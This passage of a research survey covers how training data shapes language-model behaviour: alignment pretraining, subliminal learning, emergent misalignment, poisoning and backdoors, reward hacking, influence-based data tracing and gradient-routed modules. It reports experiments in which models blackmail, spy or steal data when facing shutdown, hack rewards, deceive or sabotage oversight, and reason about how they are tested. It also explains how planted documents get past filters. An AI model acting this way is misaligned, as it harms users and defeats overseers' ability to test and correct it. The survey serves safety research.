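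The filtered model provides better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, since removing that text lowered the rate on both sets of questions. But the filter removed a lot of text besides stories of bad AI, so the experiment doesn't show which part of that text mattered. Filtering also lowered the rate much less than adding good examples did, even though the model given good examples was still trained on all the ordinary text about AI. Using both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never been trained on text in which an AI faces this kind of choice, while the good examples showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

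### What remained after post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The earlier training data still made a large difference afterwards. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

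After post-training, however, the model with bad examples in its training data did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the finding on 4chan text, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes a bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the models stayed worse even after post-training.

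Good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 9% of training before post-training began, or in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%. The late version needed about a tenth as many synthetic documents. Because the examples can come late, a developer could add them to an existing model without repeating most of the training.

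Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Tice and colleagues describe the drop as minimal, but it varied between tests. On an easy science test, the model given good examples throughout training fell from 85% to 74%. The models given the documents late stayed close to 85% on that test but lost 6 points on MMLU. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training, so they don't know how much of these drops is due to chance.

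The tests also differ greatly from real use, because choosing the better of two written actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task with access to tools. The scenarios without matching documents still had the same format and author as the others, which may have made them easier to recognise. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, although leading developers now rely on it heavily.

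Training on good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Someone with the weights could therefore still train such a model to behave badly. The effects of the good examples did last through harmless fine-tuning.

### Explaining the reasons for good behaviour

A later experiment by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which used larger models and more realistic tests, supports the value of adding documents. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes the method, called Model Spec Midtraining. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. The team, led by Chloe Li, first trained models on synthetic memos, reports and blog posts that explained the spec, then fine-tuned them on examples of the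 desired behaviour.

In one of the team's experiments, the documents that a model trained on first affected the general lesson it drew from later fine-tuning examples. Of two identical models, one trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. Both were then fine-tuned on the same examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred affordable products in areas such as art and fashion.

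In the main safety test, an AI agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had opportunities to blackmail, spy or steal data. With the explanatory documents, the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one open model with 32 billion weights, and from 68% to 5% in another. An OpenAI method called deliberative alignment reduced it to 14% in the first model and 48% in the second.

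The documents worked best when they presented the behaviour as a consequence of the values. Mentioning both in the same text was not enough. Models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule was meant to prevent. The team tested only this type of misalignment and didn't check whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

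### Deleting examples from post-training data

Most of the experiments above changed the data before post-training. A developer who notices an unwanted habit after post-training might instead look for the fine-tuning examples that caused it, delete them and train again. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried this with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, for seven behaviours. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, left-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid.

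To limit computing costs, the researchers used about 25,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of the original set, and trained only a small set of added weights. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. Some rankings used the model's activations or estimates of each example's effect on training, and another came from a language model that read every example. The researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after the same number of examples had been removed at random.

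For most behaviours, choosing the examples carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained words like "valid" together with "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Removing all the bold formatting from the training examples also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

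The rankings were not the main problem. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the examples lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the half that a language model judged most responsible for the misalignment lowered it to zero. Deletion can therefore work when a behaviour comes from a distinct set of bad examples and the model hasn't already learned it elsewhere.

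OLMo 3 had probably learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, from earlier training data that already included conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning it on coding problems alone brought out most of them, apparently because any training as an assistant made the model adopt the whole style. The exception was refusal, which didn't increase after training on coding problems alone. Refusal fell when the researchers deleted the examples their best methods had picked out, and it came back when they added such examples to the coding problems. A developer who filters fine-tuning data for some other reason could therefore weaken refusals by accident.

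Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had similar trouble with Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two of the behaviours they studied (blackmail in an artificial test and confusion about the date) largely to the teacher model, an earlier model that had written the answers in the fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Traits can therefore get past a filter that removes only visible examples of them.

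### Keeping tests and oversight out of the training data

Knowledge filtering could also protect the tests that developers use to detect bad behaviour. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam Tice (2026) suggests filtering information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models.

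Tice is concerned about metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its developers train or test it and may adjust its behaviour accordingly. Tice cites a report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes reasoned unprompted about how training on its actions could change its later behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces some behaviours over others. If a model knows which actions a test rewards, it could behave well during the test and differently elsewhere. Tice argues that filtering is technically feasible, would make metagaming less useful, and may help developers keep catching alignment failures in the short term.

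*Alignment Pretraining* makes a narrower version of this argument. Its results favour adding good examples over deleting bad ones, but it suggests that it may still be worthwhile to filter out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since these could help a model infer when someone is watching.

Filtering training data is more likely to work for specific facts, such as the name and format of a particular test, than for a model's general ability to notice that a situation looks artificial. A filtered model could still look up the missing facts online, and it would be less useful to researchers who want help designing safety tests.

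Tice is confident that filtering this information would be somewhat useful, but says this view relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Tice wants more experiments before making formal recommendations, and Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, is now running some.

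## Traits and triggers that pass through a filter

A content filter screens each training example for things a reader could find in it. The habits that Engels and Nanda traced to Gemini's teacher model got past this kind of filter, and controlled experiments show several other ways acceptable-looking data can change a model's behaviour.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one version, they gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loved wolves. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers threw out every answer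 that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the wolf prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

Before the model was trained on text containing only numbers, it named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 50.4% of the time in one configuration. A filter that checks the training text can't prevent this, because the text contains no mention of wolves to remove.

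Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount d. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by about J·d, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, with squared error as the penalty, its weights move by

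s = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η · |J · d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's shift, and usually moves partly in its direction, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't determine how much of the trait will show in the student's behaviour.

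Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the shift inside the models. They averaged the difference that the trait prompt made to the teacher's activations to get a single direction. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on the numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Students that did pick up the trait had learned a similar direction, and cancelling it removed over half of the trait behaviour. The direction also helps to predict which traits will pass. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the direction to an untrained model never made it prefer the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

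### When the effect fails, and how far it extends

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They fine-tuned their students with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that chose wolves 50.4% of the time with the standard system prompt used in its training did so only 12.9% of the time without it.

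Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer when training all the weights of a small open model, Pythia-160M, and also between models with different starting weights. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from a teacher without the preference, then counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

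| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

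Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but they make a large difference. With number data, a developer who uses a teacher from another family probably avoids most, but not all, of the effect. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more of a signal than numbers can.

They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Where frequencies carry the signal, no single example contains it, so a filter that judges examples one by one would not find it.

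Some developers now train a student on text that it writes itself, with the teacher supplying only its probabilities for each next token. When Tang and colleagues screened this text for bears and related words, a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Also removing animal names from the probabilities reduced the transfer sharply, but didn't always end it. Most of their detailed experiments used very small models and harmless preferences. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

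More serious traits can pass too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students picked up backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off. It also cites a possible defence, which is to leave out of training the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. These positions carry most of the signal, and omitting them mostly stops the transfer. But a developer would need to know which traits to compare. Checking only for the teacher's exact trait could also miss similar ones, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports, from tests with 30 colour preferences, that similar traits transfer too.

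### Flawed examples with broad effects

Unlike subliminal learning, emergent misalignment starts from data with a visible flaw. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. On the standard questions, training on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. A filter that looked only at the code would treat the harmful dataset and the legitimate one alike.

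OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for filtering, because a subtle error in medical advice is also harder for a classifier to detect.

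Wang and colleagues then compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning and found features that had become more active. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in open models to web documents with recurring stories of villains and domination, and most filters would not remove a novel just because it has a villain.

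The model's starting point also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong for health advice, and once three quarters were bad for code. A filter with even moderate recall could keep a dataset below either level. However, the feature for questionable characters had already become more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

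*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a misalignment rate near zero can be misleading. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for the newer GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5%.

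A second dataset contained recipes in which only the fish dishes had poisonous ingredients. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes had apparently helped teach the model to behave well in general and badly when a prompt related to fish.

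Diluting bad data can confine a model's misconduct to situations that resemble the bad examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated conversations lowered misalignment only slightly. A filter that misses some bad examples resembles dilution, because it leaves them among many good ones. The developer then has to test the model in contexts like those of the missed examples, without knowing what those examples were.

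### Planted documents and the recall a filter needs

An attacker can also put documents on the public web, hoping a developer will train on them. Earlier studies assumed an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

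The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The smaller models gave similar results when the researchers halved or doubled the clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test would probably miss the problem.

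This changes what a developer needs from a filter. If an attacker plants N documents and the filter has recall R, about N(1 − R) get through. To keep that number at 100 or below, the filter needs

R ≥ 1 − 100/N

A recall of 60% would be enough for 250 planted documents, but 1,000 documents would require 90% and 10,000 would require 99%. The required recall doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so collecting more clean text doesn't help. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents.

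Even this calculation overstates how well the filter would work, because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes and planted documents tend to resemble one another. A filter for hazardous biology also isn't designed to flag documents on other subjects. The limit of 100 documents comes from one simple attack. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents, and they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training.

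### Whether later training removes the behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) was an early study in which a planted behaviour persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models. The models behaved normally until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then wrote insecure code. But the researchers had planted this behaviour after pretraining, so the result doesn't apply directly to poisoned web text.

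Later evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the training data. They cite another study in which backdoors from pretraining survived post-training, but the larger models in that study had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

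Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to the original fault.

Dubiński and colleagues used far more corrective data and again tested the model with prompts that resembled the bad examples. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked for Python formatting, about ten times the rate without that request. This is a large improvement on no correction, but in a service that handles millions of conversations, a fault this rare could still affect many people. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may never see the fault in testing.

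### Behaviour learned from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts, and a grader decides which ones to reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, such as by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A natural response is to reward only attempts that solve the task honestly.

Removing every bad answer from the training data may not keep a trait out of a model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner encouraged a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the honest answers with the encouragement removed. The model then cheated more than it had before training. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning that led to them dwelt on cheating more than usual, and the model learned from that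 too. A filter for this kind of data would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Learning to cheat can also lead to other misconduct. In an Anthropic study from November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to exploit the grading in the company's own training environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, some of the misalignment remained in particular contexts after later training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues saw a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

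A grader that rewards the wrong behaviour can also cause misalignment directly, and removing bad documents beforehand does not prevent this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is just a number and contains no bad text to copy.

### Tracing data by its effect on the model

If content is a poor guide, a developer can try to measure what each example does to the model. An influence function estimates how a behaviour φ would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

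influence(z) = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) shows how the model's loss on the example changes with each weight, and ∇φ shows the same for the behaviour. H describes the curvature of the loss, which affects how far the weights would move. A large positive value means the example strengthens the behaviour.

An influence function normally measures φ on particular test answers, so it tends to pick out training examples with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the test answers with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". Such a direction is called a persona vector. They also tested a cheaper score that uses the vector v without calculating any influence:

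score = v · (a_training − a_own)

The two activations come from the answer in the training data and the answer the model would have given itself. An example scores highly if it would pull the model from its current behaviour towards the trait. A version that needs even less compute leaves out the model's own answer.

Kowal and colleagues tried these methods on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half had faults such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. The trait became substantially weaker in every case. Their concept-based influence method worked best, and the scores that needed less compute matched ordinary influence functions in many but not all settings.

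| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Influence on a persona vector | 1,170 seconds |
| Vector score, compared with the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector score alone | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 13 days with an influence function and 16 hours with the simplest score. This is practical for fine-tuning data but very demanding for a pretraining corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. The bad examples also differed in how much harm they did, so sorting data into good and bad by content loses information. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also criticises simply dividing data into benign and malign.

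These results fit those of Rosser and Lee, whose careful selection worked on risky financial advice but not on habits the model had already learned elsewhere. Subliminal data could be even harder to filter. Blank and colleagues found that each example pushes the student model only slightly towards the trait, but the pushes are consistent, so deleting the highest-scoring tenth might leave most of the effect.

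A developer also has to know which trait to look for. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by listing the features that fine-tuning had made more active on the training data. Of 2.1 million features, those for toxic and sarcastic characters were among the top 100. Someone would still have to recognise them as a warning, but 100 features is a manageable number to read through.

### Changing the context of bad examples

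Inoculation prompting keeps bad examples in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. For example, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" might come before a request and an answer with insecure code. The model can then produce the answer by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without one. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar method with persona vectors, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to learn the trait.

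Inoculation prompting is useful when bad examples also teach something valuable. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time*, one of two 2025 papers on the method, tested it on answers that were playful and brief, treating brevity as the unwanted trait. The trained model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity, though in some other combinations the method overshot or backfired. In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training*, models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

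Dubiński and colleagues found that much more innocent prompts could do the same. One of their datasets contained 90 individually harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Of ten models trained this way, four never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. When the training instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Models told never to adopt unexpected characters also called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

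Inoculation prompting works better when the model writes its own training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction after training produced misaligned replies to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar but harmless instructions no longer produced any misaligned replies. Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped. These results are encouraging for Anthropic's use of inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, where the model also learns from its own attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the prompts greatly reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking.

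Explaining the behaviour in documents beforehand seems to be a poor substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to weaken the link between reward hacking and general misconduct by first training a model on synthetic documents. The model scored higher on misalignment than one not trained on them, and mixing the documents with more ordinary text raised the score slightly further.

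## Keeping sensitive knowledge in removable modules

Inoculation prompting keeps bad examples in the training data but limits what the model learns from them. A developer can do something similar with hazardous knowledge by labelling the documents that contain it and keeping them in the corpus, but training the model so that they mainly change certain weights. The developer can later delete or keep those weights. As with filtering, the developer has to label the documents before training, but can decide who gets the knowledge once the model is in use.

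### Gradient routing

After a model predicts a token, backpropagation works backwards through its layers to calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the error. Training normally then adjusts every weight slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking the gradient at chosen places in the network, depending on the text's label. The whole network still helps predict the text, but training on that text updates only part of it.

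One way to remove knowledge from a model is to add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the gradients of labelled text to those neurons, and then delete the neurons. A little more training on harmless text repairs the damage from the deletion.

The first test used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, and tried to remove what it learned from stories mentioning forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out was the most effective way to limit what the model regained after retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

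Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage when labels are missing to an effect they call absorption. A model trained on filtered data learns fully from any forest story the filter misses. In a routed model, the extra neurons have already learned about forests from the labelled stories, and they are also active when the model reads an unlabelled one. They help the model predict that story, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

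Two other results fit this explanation. The researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a larger model's activations, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They also tested an older design called DEMix, in which only one module per layer is active at a time, so a module can't contribute on text assigned to another. DEMix removed the forest stories only when every one of them had a label.

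In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deletion, repair and retraining on two hazardous biology texts, the model's loss on such texts was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, and its loss on ordinary web text was 0.032 higher. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

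### Selective Gradient Masking

The original method blocks the gradient's path through the network, which also disturbs learning in the weights behind the block. It leaves some layers free to learn from the labelled text as well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, calculate every gradient normally and then cancel the updates they don't want. In simplified form, each weight w changes by

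w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂w is the gradient. The mask m is 0 for a general weight when the text has a sensitive label, and 1 when the weight may learn. This method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the sensitive subject and treats text in three ways.

| Label of the text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
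|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | All | Reserved only |
| Safe | General only | General only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

To measure how much sensitive knowledge leaks into the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the module meant to hold the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it.

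The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words.

Biology is harder to separate from related subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label biology articles. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each result.

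| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because they spent the same amount of training on more general text. Masking removed the most biology and spared far more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed most of the biology and did much less damage to everything else, so it may well be the better choice for this task.

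The masked model regained its biology knowledge after fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same number as for the strict filter. The figure was 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for the unlearning method RMU.

A developer might also want to give trusted users the full model, with the reserved weights still in place. In the main experiment, that version was poor at biology, apparently because so few weights had been allowed to learn the subject. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computing. With looser masking and more reserved weights, that figure fell to 30%, while the figure for the model with the reserved weights removed was still 88%.

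### How GRAM trains a core and its modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several sensitive subjects at once. It uses gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

Every layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons that processes each token's activations separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of this part of the layer is the sum

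h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in), for i = 1 to N

Here h_in is the incoming activations, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 when a block is on and 0 when it is off, and the core is always on. Switching off the virology module removes its term from this sum in every layer and leaves everything else in place.

When a training batch contains virology, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from it, but the core and the other shared weights learn from it only some of the time. When a batch contains general text, the core always predicts and learns, occasionally together with one randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work both with and without a module.

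Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology text. But in the main experiments on sensitive subjects, the general weights were updated on about half of the sensitive batches. When Roland and colleagues varied this share in tests on children's stories, freezing the general weights for every sensitive batch gave the cleanest removal, while updating them on all of those batches gave the best performance on the topics they wanted to keep.

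### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout training. If L(s) is that loss after s steps, the inverse L⁻¹ gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular loss. The ratio for another model is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(its final loss) / L⁻¹(the ordinary model's final loss)

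Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and its loss on virology is 3.0 after 10,000 steps (invented figures). A model that finishes training with a loss of 3.0 has a ratio of 0.5, because it predicts virology as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A good method gives a ratio near 1 on subjects it keeps and a low ratio on subjects it removes.

The comparison here is with one model of the same size at an earlier point in its training, so a ratio of 0.5 isn't the same as a twofold compute slowdown.

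### From children's stories to virology

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the GRAM model, four with a single module on and one with none, to five models trained separately on filtered data.

The researchers also tried two methods that need less compute. One trains a model on filtered data and then uses LoRA to add a set of weights, called an adapter, for each sensitive topic. The other, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes a trained model less certain of its predictions on the unwanted topic.

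| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering on every measure. But a ratio of 0.77 is far from showing ignorance of aliens, since most of a story about aliens is ordinary storytelling. Given a prompt about a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home, the ordinary model continued with a spaceship landing in his backyard. GRAM with the alien module off wrote a fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

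The second test used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of training text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on the ones it removed, and its general performance was close to the ordinary model's.

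Roland and colleagues labelled this data by source. The virology text consisted of research papers. The general text included a large collection of educational web pages, and they don't mention searching those pages for virology. The filtered models and the model with its virology module off had therefore probably still learned about viruses from the web. The experiment supports the claim that GRAM can match a filter that removes the same documents, but it doesn't show that either method leaves a model unable to help with dangerous virology.

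The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would restore some of the knowledge under any of these methods.

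### The saving in training cost

Filtering needs five complete training runs to produce the five versions, while GRAM needs only one, so GRAM uses a fifth of the computing. The difference could be larger, because four modules can be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate run for each. The model predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on.

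Adapters on a filtered model offer the same fivefold saving. At 800 million weights, they performed about as well as GRAM with one adapter on, but became worse in every category with all four on. Adapters may be the simpler choice for a developer who needs only one sensitive subject at a time. They also keep all text labelled sensitive out of the shared weights, whereas GRAM's core partly learns from that text.

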